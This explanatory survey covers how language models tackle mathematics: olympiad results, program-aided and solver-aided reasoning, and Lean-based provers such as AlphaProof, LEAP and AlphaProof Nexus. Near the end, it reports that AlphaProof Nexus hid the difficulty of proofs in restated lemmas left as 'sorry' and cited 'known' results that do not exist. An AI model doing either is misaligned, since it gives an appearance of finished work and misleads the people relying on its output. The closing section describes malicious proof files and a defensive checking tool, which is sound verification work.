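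The same uncertainty applies to proof planning. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models explore alternatives more often, as R1 did on DeepRD's graphs before it lost track of the links. It is much harder to show that the training teaches them to recognise a promising step they would never otherwise have tried.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) tests proof writing, and its problems are new each year. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems completely and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher.

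OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model under the time limits set for International Math Olympiad (IMO) contestants. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a statement that the model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, which OpenAI published online. Willison notes that OpenAI wasn't taking part officially, whereas IMO coordinators certified Google's score.

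Google's system was a version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them, so its score reflects parallel sampling as well as long chains. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system worked purely in natural language, without the company's formal proof systems. OpenAI's model was not allowed to use tools such as a calculator or a proof checker, but it could still have written many attempts and selected one. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports criticism that OpenAI had disclosed too little about how the model was built.

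Special prompting doesn't seem to have been essential. A DeepMind researcher told The Decoder that a Deep Think system without IMO problems or contest-specific instructions could reach the same score. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose and trained by reinforcement learning. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, credited the model's performance to new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. It is unclear from OpenAI's results whether these techniques included a learned verifier like DeepSeek's.

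These scores came only months after human graders gave the best publicly available reasoning model about 25 percent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The spring graders scored single solutions from released models, while the July systems used hours of computation and unreleased training methods. Because of these differences, the improvement is real but can't be credited to longer chains alone.

### Full marks in 2026

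In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's IMO. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote, solved all six problems for 42 points. Huawei announced the same result for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks (*IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática*, Estado de Minas, 2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline.

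InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports RedNote's statement that the test rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. RedNote's model mixed reasoning in prose with Python. A program can search small cases or confirm a calculation far more reliably than a written chain can, so the result measures the model and its tool together. But a Python run usually can't prove a statement about infinitely many numbers, and the submitted solutions still had to do that.

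Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, privately tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, whose AxiomProver writes formal proofs, on the same problems. Das reported on LinkedIn that all four also got perfect scores of 42, which makes it unlikely that the Chinese companies' results were flukes. But one person's report of a private test is weaker evidence than a score from the contest's own graders, especially when a point can depend on whether a step needs more justification.

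By 2026, several trained systems could plan and write proofs that most of the world's best school-age mathematicians could not complete under exam conditions. This is compatible with Saparov and He's conclusion that prompting would not be enough, because these systems relied on far more than prompting. But the results refute the broader claim that language models can't learn to plan proofs.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's manuscripts

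Olympiad problems need little advanced theory, but FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes harder problems from modern mathematics, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem left unsolved by earlier models. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

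FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent score measures final-answer accuracy. Luck is unlikely to explain the score because the answers are chosen to be hard to guess, but a model could still reach a correct answer through an argument with gaps. Epoch also designed the benchmark to let models write and run Python while they work, so the score doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do with a written chain alone.

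On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open math problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. It solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. The number of manuscripts overstates the number of problems solved, because there are nearly twice as many manuscripts as problems and some report only partial progress.

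*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that the model worked for an average of three hours on each result. This average doesn't show whether the model spent the time on one chain, on many parallel attempts or on checking and revising drafts. The single prompt shows only that no mathematician had to guide the model through most of the problems.

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that had not been caught before publication. One wrong sign can invalidate a long argument. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Readers can rely on the checker for those results, but they have to follow the written argument in the other papers.

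## Passing steps to programs and logic solvers

A language model can translate a problem into code or logical formulas and leave the steps to an ordinary program. The program carries them out without error, but the answer can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the problem.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing (turning the text into a precise representation), planning (choosing the steps) and execution (carrying them out). Methods differ in which of these stages the model performs itself.

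| Method | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Model | Model | Model |
| Python program | Model | Model | Interpreter |
| Formulas for a solver | Model | Solver | Solver |

### Word problems as Python programs

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the Codex model exemplars that answer each question with a short Python program. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. A program for it could look like this:

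```
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money - spent
```

The model writes these lines, and a Python interpreter runs them and returns 8. If Olivia starts with $15,687, only the first line changes, and the interpreter returns 15,672 just as reliably.

On GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6 percent with chains of thought and 72.0 percent with programs. The gap was much wider on GSM-HARD, for which Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex scored 23.1 percent there with chains and 61.2 percent with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the model wrote nearly the same chain for the large numbers as for the small ones, so its steps were mostly right and the errors came from arithmetic.

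GSM-HARD has two weaknesses. Most of its answer key comes from programs that PAL generated for GSM8K, rerun with larger numbers. A program that reached the original answer by luck would put a wrong answer in the key, though the researchers checked 25 programs and found none like this. Some of the altered problems are also absurd. One describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and the answer key gives a negative number of yellow cars.

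The interpreter accounts for most of the gain. When Codex had to give the result itself straight after writing the program, it scored 23.2 percent on GSM8K, barely more than the 19.7 percent it scored with no steps.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed almost the same method at the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. It raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K and from 40.4 to 64.5 percent on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports with figures in the millions. Using a calculator to correct the equations in ordinary chains raised the GSM8K score only to 65.4 percent. A program can also repeat a step 50 times in a loop or pass an equation to SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

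GPT-4 also scored higher with programs than with chains of thought, rising from 92.0 to 97.2 percent on GSM8K and from 58.2 to 74.0 percent on FinQA. Voting reduces this advantage because it already removes many random errors. With 40 samples per GSM8K problem, Codex scored 80.4 percent with PAL's programs and 78.0 percent with chains of thought.

The model has to be good at writing code. An early GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5 percent with chains but only 8.6 percent with programs. Variable names also matter, even though they don't affect how the program runs. Replacing names like "money" with single letters cut PAL's GSM8K score from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, below the score with chains, and adding comments in plain English raised it to 69.0. The words seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

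Executing a calculation exactly doesn't correct a misreading of the problem. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery has 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a grocery. The chain calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, but it should add the returned loaves to get 74. An interpreter would also return 62 for that expression. Chen and colleagues examined 198 of their method's answers that were scored as wrong on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions. In 47 percent the program used wrong values, in 33 percent it did the wrong calculation, and in 15 percent it did both. They judged the remaining answers to be right.

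### Letting a solver choose the steps

A Python program still contains a plan. In the problem that LaMDA got wrong, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. To solve it, a program has to subtract 30, halve the result to get the silver coins and then add 30 for the gold. A constraint solver needs only the two facts:

```
gold + silver = 110
gold = silver + 30
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy both lines and finds 70 gold and 40 silver. SatLM works this way. The model writes down the problem's conditions, in roughly the order of the text, and a solver called Z3 finds the answer. Ye and colleagues compared this with chains of thought and programs, using Codex and one greedily decoded answer per problem. Accuracy is in percent.

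| Problems | Chains | Programs | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K problems solved with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Textbook algebra | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| ProofWriter, five-step proofs | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Law school admission puzzles | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |

On ordinary GSM8K problems, the order of the steps is usually clear from the story, and SatLM does no better than programs. It does better on problems where the order has to be worked out. Ye and colleagues also had the model solve its own formulas in words. On the problems with systems of equations, the model scored 54.5 percent this way, better than with a normal chain but well below the solver. They then read 40 cases that only the solver got right. In 72.5 percent of them, the model had chosen wrong steps, and in the rest it had miscalculated.

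A solver can also expose some bad translations. If the formulas contradict each other, it finds no solution, and if the model has left out a fact, it may find several. It cannot detect a wrong translation that is consistent and complete. On the problems with systems of equations, SatLM gave an answer in 90 percent of cases, and 77 percent of those answers were right. Python programs gave an answer in 96 percent of cases, but only 45 percent of those answers were right.

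### Deduction with a logic solver

The same approach works for deduction. Here is a small problem in the style of PrOntoQA, where "¬" means "not".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every wumpus is a zumpus. | Wumpus(x) → Zumpus(x) |
| Every zumpus is a dumpus. | Zumpus(x) → Dumpus(x) |
| Zumpuses are not hot. | Zumpus(x) → ¬Hot(x) |
| Rex is a wumpus. | Wumpus(Rex) |
| True or false: Rex is hot. | Hot(Rex)? |

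A solver that works forward applies every rule whose conditions are met. It derives Zumpus(Rex), then both Dumpus(Rex) and ¬Hot(Rex), so the answer is "false". A branch like "Rex is a dumpus", which could mislead InstructGPT, adds only a fraction of a second to the solver's running time.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses four solvers, each for a different kind of problem. The model translates the problem for the solver using a few exemplars, the solver runs, and a final step turns the result into an answer. If a grammatical error stops the translation from running, the system uses an ordinary chain of thought instead. These are the results with GPT-4, in percent.

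| Dataset | Chains | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, five hops, fictional | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO, problems written by experts | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction, putting objects in order | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| AR-LSAT, law school admission puzzles | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The first row shows that GPT-4 did surprisingly well without a solver on PrOntoQA, a dataset on which InstructGPT had done poorly a year earlier, and that adding the solver made its results worse. The score counts only true-or-false answers, not proofs. All the PrOntoQA translations ran, so the 17 percent of answers that were wrong probably came from formulas that were grammatical but misstated the problem.

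Real exam questions caused a different difficulty, since two thirds of the AR-LSAT translations didn't run. Pan and colleagues tried sending the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 so it could correct its translations. On FOLIO, this raised the share that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, but the accuracy of those translations fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent. An error message can point out a missing bracket but not a mistake in meaning, such as GPT-4's confusion of "above" with "below" in one failure that Pan and colleagues describe.

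### What goes wrong in translation

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied these errors most closely in *LINC*. In their system, a model translates each problem ten times into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". For each translation, the theorem prover Prover9 labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain, and the system returns the most common label.

On ProofWriter's simple sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3 percent with LINC, 26 points higher than with chain-of-thought prompting, and its accuracy barely changed as proofs got longer. StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher with LINC's prover than GPT-4 did with chain-of-thought prompting. But on FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent with LINC and 75.3 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

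Olausson and colleagues found three kinds of translation error:

- The model leaves out something too obvious for the text to mention. A rule says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. Unless the model also writes that Harry is a person, the prover can't apply the rule.
- The model packs several facts into one symbol. If a single symbol stands for "Nazi German politician", the prover can't conclude that the man was German.
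- The formulas break the grammar of the logic, often because the model uses one name in two incompatible ways. This happened in 13 percent of GPT-4's translations and 38 percent of StarCoder+'s.

The first two errors remove information and rarely add any, so LINC tends to answer "uncertain" too often. When it answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for chains. But it correctly identified only 60 percent of the statements that were true or false, while chains identified 75 percent.

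The two methods also often fail on different problems. Both methods failed on only 21 of the 182 FOLIO problems, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. Always choosing the right method for each problem would therefore give a score of 88 percent. This small overlap may partly explain why Logic-LM did better than chains on FOLIO while LINC didn't, since Logic-LM used a chain whenever its translation failed to run. The Logic-LM and LINC experiments also differed in their prompts, use of voting and choice of problems.

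### AlphaGeometry

A logic puzzle states every object needed to solve it, but a geometry proof often depends on a point or line that the problem doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many to choose from. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which uses a language model only to propose these additions.

The other half of the system is a symbolic engine. It starts from the given facts and applies a fixed list of geometric rules, along with algebra for angles, ratios and distances, until it reaches the goal or nothing new follows. Because the number of points is fixed, the engine can derive everything its rules imply. If that doesn't include the goal, the model proposes one new construction, and the engine runs again with the construction added.

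For example, suppose the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC. The engine finds no proof from the given facts, so the model proposes the midpoint D of BC. Now BD = DC, AB = AC, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. Harder problems take several rounds, and the system explores up to 512 sets of constructions in parallel.

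Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate the training data. They created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, derived whatever followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a theorem concerned only points A, B and C but its proof also used D, the training example presented D as a construction the solver had to invent. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed such constructions.

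The test set has 30 geometry problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000, which people translated into the system's language.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from a prompted GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Prompting GPT-4 to suggest constructions raised the number of problems solved by one, while AlphaGeometry's model, which was trained to suggest them, raised it by 11. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to pick useful steps from an unlimited range.

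Later work suggests that the model contributes less than it first appeared. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that purely symbolic methods, including Wu's method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations, can solve 21 of the 30 problems. Adding these methods to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), an engine that added extra points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and one that chose them by simple rules solved 28. On this test, a good engine and a large number of guesses can evidently replace a trained model. The paper also warns that AlphaGeometry can print erroneous proofs, possibly because of programming mistakes, so an olympiad gold medallist checked the new system's proofs by hand.

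### AlphaGeometry 2 and the limits of its language

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to nearly every part of AlphaGeometry. A new engine cut the average running time on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. Several searches now run in parallel and share the facts they prove. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the first version, 16 for the new engine alone and about 41 for an average gold medallist.

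Search mattered as much as the models' first outputs. Of the 26 problems that need a construction, the models solved two with greedy decoding and nine with 32 random samples, both without tree search. Chervonyi and colleagues also had the models write whole proofs without the engine. Most of the individual steps were sound, but the models couldn't produce a complete proof, a pattern Saparov and He had already seen in InstructGPT.

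At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 30 seconds by adding a single point to the diagram, and its proof earned full marks. Google DeepMind used this system for the problem rather than AlphaProof, its general prover, which works in the formal language Lean. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Lean's library lacked so much basic geometry that even stating many such problems was impractical.

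AlphaGeometry 2's specialised language can express 88 percent of the olympiad geometry problems, but not those involving inequalities, solid geometry or an arbitrary number of points. Two problems that the language can express remained unsolved because the engine has no rules for techniques such as inversion. Translating problems into the language is a further obstacle. With a few dozen exemplars and five attempts per problem, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems.

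Outside geometry, a prover may search forever for a proof of a conclusion that doesn't follow, because no program can settle every question in first-order logic, as Church and Turing proved in 1936. Ye and colleagues note that solvers also slow down on formulas with nonlinear arithmetic or nested uses of "all" and "some". An engine can't list every consequence of the facts about whole numbers, because there are infinitely many, and a proof about all whole numbers usually needs induction on a statement that someone has to invent.

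### Solvers and reasoning models

Direct comparisons between solver-aided systems and reasoning models are scarce. Chervonyi and colleagues give one from early 2025, in which OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 geometry problems. General models did better in July 2025, when the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached the gold-medal standard also solved that year's geometry problem. One problem is too few to judge how they would do on all 50, but the result shows that a general model can find a geometry proof at this level without a symbolic engine.

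There is also less reason to use programs for plain arithmetic now that GPT-5 can add more than 2,000 numbers in a single chain. Developers still let strong models run code, as RedNote did at the 2026 olympiad. These models choose which calculations to run as code, whereas PAL and Logic-LM translate every problem into code or symbolic form.

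## Pairing a language model with a formal proof checker

AlphaGeometry's engine finds proof steps itself, but only in plane geometry. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can express almost any mathematics, but a person or a language model has to find most of the steps. Lean then checks every step, so checking a model's proof doesn't depend on a vote, a learned verifier or a human grader.

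### A small proof in Lean

This Lean code proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers and ∃ means "there is".

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m + 1)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n + 1) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n + 1
  omega
```

Everything before "by" states the theorem. The four lines after it are tactics, the steps of the proof. Lean runs them in order and keeps a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved.

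| Tactic | Facts available | Goal left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a and b are odd | Some k satisfies a + b = 2k |
| First "obtain" | a = 2m + 1 | The same |
| Second "obtain" | Also b = 2n + 1 | The same |
| "use m + n + 1" | The same | a + b = 2(m + n + 1) |
| "omega" | The same | None |

The last tactic, omega, is a small program that settles simple arithmetic with whole numbers. With no goals left, the proof is complete.

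If the third line were "use m + n", Lean would accept it, because any natural number is allowed there. But the new goal would be a + b = 2(m + n), which is false, so omega would fail. Choosing m + n is a valid step that doesn't lead to a proof, like the misleading steps that Saparov and He found in InstructGPT's proofs. Lean immediately shows what remains to be proved after each step, but it doesn't plan the proof.

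An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then treats the goal as closed and prints a warning, so the author can test the rest of the argument before filling the gap.

Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. Running the tactics produces a full record of the proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that record. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before Lean accepts it. A badly written tactic can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass unless the kernel has a bug.

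Proofs can also cite Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. For example, a proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can use the library's version instead of proving it again.

Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service that completes Lean proofs, reports that the language model accounts for 86 percent of the running time and Lean for 9 percent.

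### Searching over tactics

Lean provides the clearly defined steps that a search over ordinary mathematical text lacks. Each step is a tactic, and the state is the list of goals. If two tactics leave the same goals, a search program can merge the two branches.

GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, used this kind of search with an older proof checker called Metamath. A transformer proposed several steps for a goal, the checker rejected the illegal ones, and the search continued from the most promising goal according to the model's probabilities.

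A single proof step often splits a goal into several. To prove that two statements are equivalent, for instance, a prover has to show that each implies the other. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to handle this by multiplying the estimated chances of proving each goal that a step creates. A step that leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45, less than a step that leaves one goal with a chance of 0.6. The system also learned from its own searches, which improved its estimates and the steps it proposed in later searches.

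The number of possible next steps is still unlimited because "use" accepts any number or formula, and the model has to generate m + n + 1.

### Sketches with gaps

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) used Isabelle, another proof assistant, and worked from an outline to the details, as mathematicians usually do. A person or a model first writes a proof in prose. A language model then turns it into a formal sketch that states the main intermediate results but leaves their proofs open, and an automatic prover tries to fill each gap. In the odd-number example, the sketch might state that a + b = (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) and that this equals 2(m + n + 1), leaving both equations for the prover to prove.

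*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) combined such sketches with reinforcement learning. A general model divides a theorem into lemmas, a smaller model proves them, and the assembled proofs become training examples. The prover then trains on its own attempts, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepts. This extends R1's simple reward for correct answers to whole proofs. The lemmas also give the prover problems that are easy enough to learn from.

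### AlphaProof

Reinforcement learning needs many problems, and few existed in Lean. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind (2024) trained a Gemini model to translate ordinary problem statements into formal ones, a process called autoformalization. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of these statements by searching over possible steps in Lean. Every proof that Lean verified became training data for AlphaProof's language model, which could then solve harder problems. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the formal statement even if it differed from the original.

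At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. During the contest, it generated variations of the problems and trained on them until it found full proofs. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than students get.

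General models have since overtaken AlphaProof in Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 formal research problems with known solutions, of which AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, matched that total for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem when it could keep revising its proof using Lean's feedback.

### Planning with lemmas in LEAP

Without feedback from a proof checker, even strong general models wrote poor Lean. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had written in Lean, half "basic" and half "advanced". The model solved seven, with 128 separate attempts per problem and no chance to correct errors. It did no better when the prompt included a correct proof in prose, which suggests that writing valid Lean was a greater obstacle than finding the argument.

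LEAP uses the same model, without further training, in a cycle of planning and checking.

1. The model writes a proof in prose, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.
2. If that fails, it proposes lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them, with "sorry" allowed only in the lemmas.
3. Lean checks the sketch, and the language model separately reviews whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
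4. The system adds the accepted lemmas to a shared graph and treats each one as a new goal.

The graph records alternative plans for proving a goal and the lemmas each plan needs. To prove the goal, the system must prove all the lemmas in at least one plan. If two plans need the same lemma, the system proves it once.

Here are the shares of problems solved, in percent.

| Method, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic | Advanced |
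|---|---|---|
| 128 separate attempts | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Numina, a general coding agent | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| LEAP | 83.3 | 56.7 |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70 percent. Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10 percent, but the starting figure, seven of 60, is about 12 percent. A single attempt without corrections succeeds about 2 percent of the time.

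Error messages account for part of the gain. With one attempt and up to 20 corrections, Gemini solved 36.6 percent of the basic problems, more than it had with 128 uncorrected attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, did slightly worse with corrections than with many uncorrected attempts. Learning from an error message seems to require general abilities that narrow training doesn't provide.

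The lemma review addresses a planning fault that Lean can't detect. When Kung and colleagues removed the review on a hard problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, the system failed in eight runs. In one, it unfolded the definitions in a goal to create a lemma, then folded them back and proposed the original goal as the next lemma. Lean accepted each step because deriving a statement from itself is valid. The test covers only one problem, but it shows why checking that steps are valid can't replace judging which ones are useful.

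LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem on the benchmark but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, where Lean still lacks much of the machinery that AlphaGeometry has.

### Competitions in 2025 and 2026

LEAP also proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom, had done so first, without human help. Axiom (2026) reports that an official proctor gave it the problems as each part of the exam began, and that AxiomProver solved eight within the exam time.

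AxiomProver was also one of the four systems that earned full marks in Das's private test on the 2026 IMO. Axiom published formal statements of the six problems, and Moalla and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove all six, each in a single run. If the Lean statement matches the contest problem, a formal proof can't lose points for a gap in the argument, as a written solution can.

### Open problems and a simple loop

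Contest problems have short, known solutions. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) instead tested their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 formal statements of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, excluding the much larger expense of finding the problems it could solve. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

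One of the nine concerns two sets of numbers, those that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (such as 1, 3, 4 and 9) and those that do so in base 4 (such as 1, 4, 5 and 16). The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number from each set have a positive "lower density", the smallest share of whole numbers that keeps recurring as the range grows. The system proved that the lower density is zero, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4.

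The count of nine somewhat overstates the number of problems solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. For the others, it settled a variant, only some of the parts, or one reading of an unclear question.

The full system runs many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which share a collection of partial proofs. Other models rank these proofs, and AlphaProof tries to fill their gaps. A much simpler version has the model write Lean code, read the errors, revise, and leave notes for its next attempt. Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised that the simpler version also solved all nine problems. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. The full system cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simpler one on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the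 others.

This comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show how many of the 353 the simple loop would have solved by itself. In a later, more informative test, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports their remaining budget, and ran them on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per result. It was a few months newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, which may explain much of the difference. A few of the 147 depended on faulty formal statements, and a stricter checker accepted 144.

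Moalla and colleagues compared a simple loop, h1, with the full AlphaProof Nexus, using the same model in both. On five of the Erdős problems, h1 did at least as well and cost no more. It lets the model edit a Lean file, search Mathlib and see errors after every edit. When an attempt fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. One successful run lasted 95 hours, and one proof was 7,124 lines long.

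These results cast some doubt on how much LEAP needs its shared graph. LEAP might beat a better simple loop by less than it beat Numina, since h1 also outperformed the coding agent that Numina runs on. But the search can still be complex when the program around the model is simple, because the model itself decides when to introduce a lemma, abandon a plan or look up a theorem, much as a reasoning model explores within a single chain. Lean checks which attempts have worked.

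Lean's feedback doesn't stop a model from avoiding the hard part of a proof. In a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failures, the partial proofs often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, then left it unproved with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't help. Other partial proofs relied on "known" results that didn't exist. A prose proof with either fault could pass as finished, but in Lean the "sorry" remained visible.

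Autonomous models with modest budgets still cannot solve most famous open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 difficult and interesting Erdős conjectures and gave five models up to $300 for each. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. A model might find a correct argument and still fail this test, because the proof may need standard theorems that are not yet in Mathlib.

### Does the theorem say what was meant?

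A Lean check shows that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the formal statement may not match the one in the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean translation of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is written as "no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3", because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

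An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition n ≤ 2, no n would meet both conditions, and the checker would accept a one-line proof.

Such errors occur in practice. When Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, they found that the formal version lacked a condition. Provers are good at finding this kind of mistake because a false statement often has a simple counterexample. Other cases are harder to notice. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that omitted the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said the code included it, but a reader who saw only that Lean code existed could easily assume so.

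Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked all the important ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

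### Added axioms and faulty checkers

Even if a theorem is stated correctly, its Lean proof may be worthless. The file may declare an axiom such as "1 = 2", from which anything follows, or change a definition that the theorem uses. Lean code can also run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could be written to tamper with the check.

A tool called Comparator guards against these tricks. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that it checks that the submitted theorem and all its definitions match a trusted copy of the statement, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It compiles the submission in isolation, then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment.

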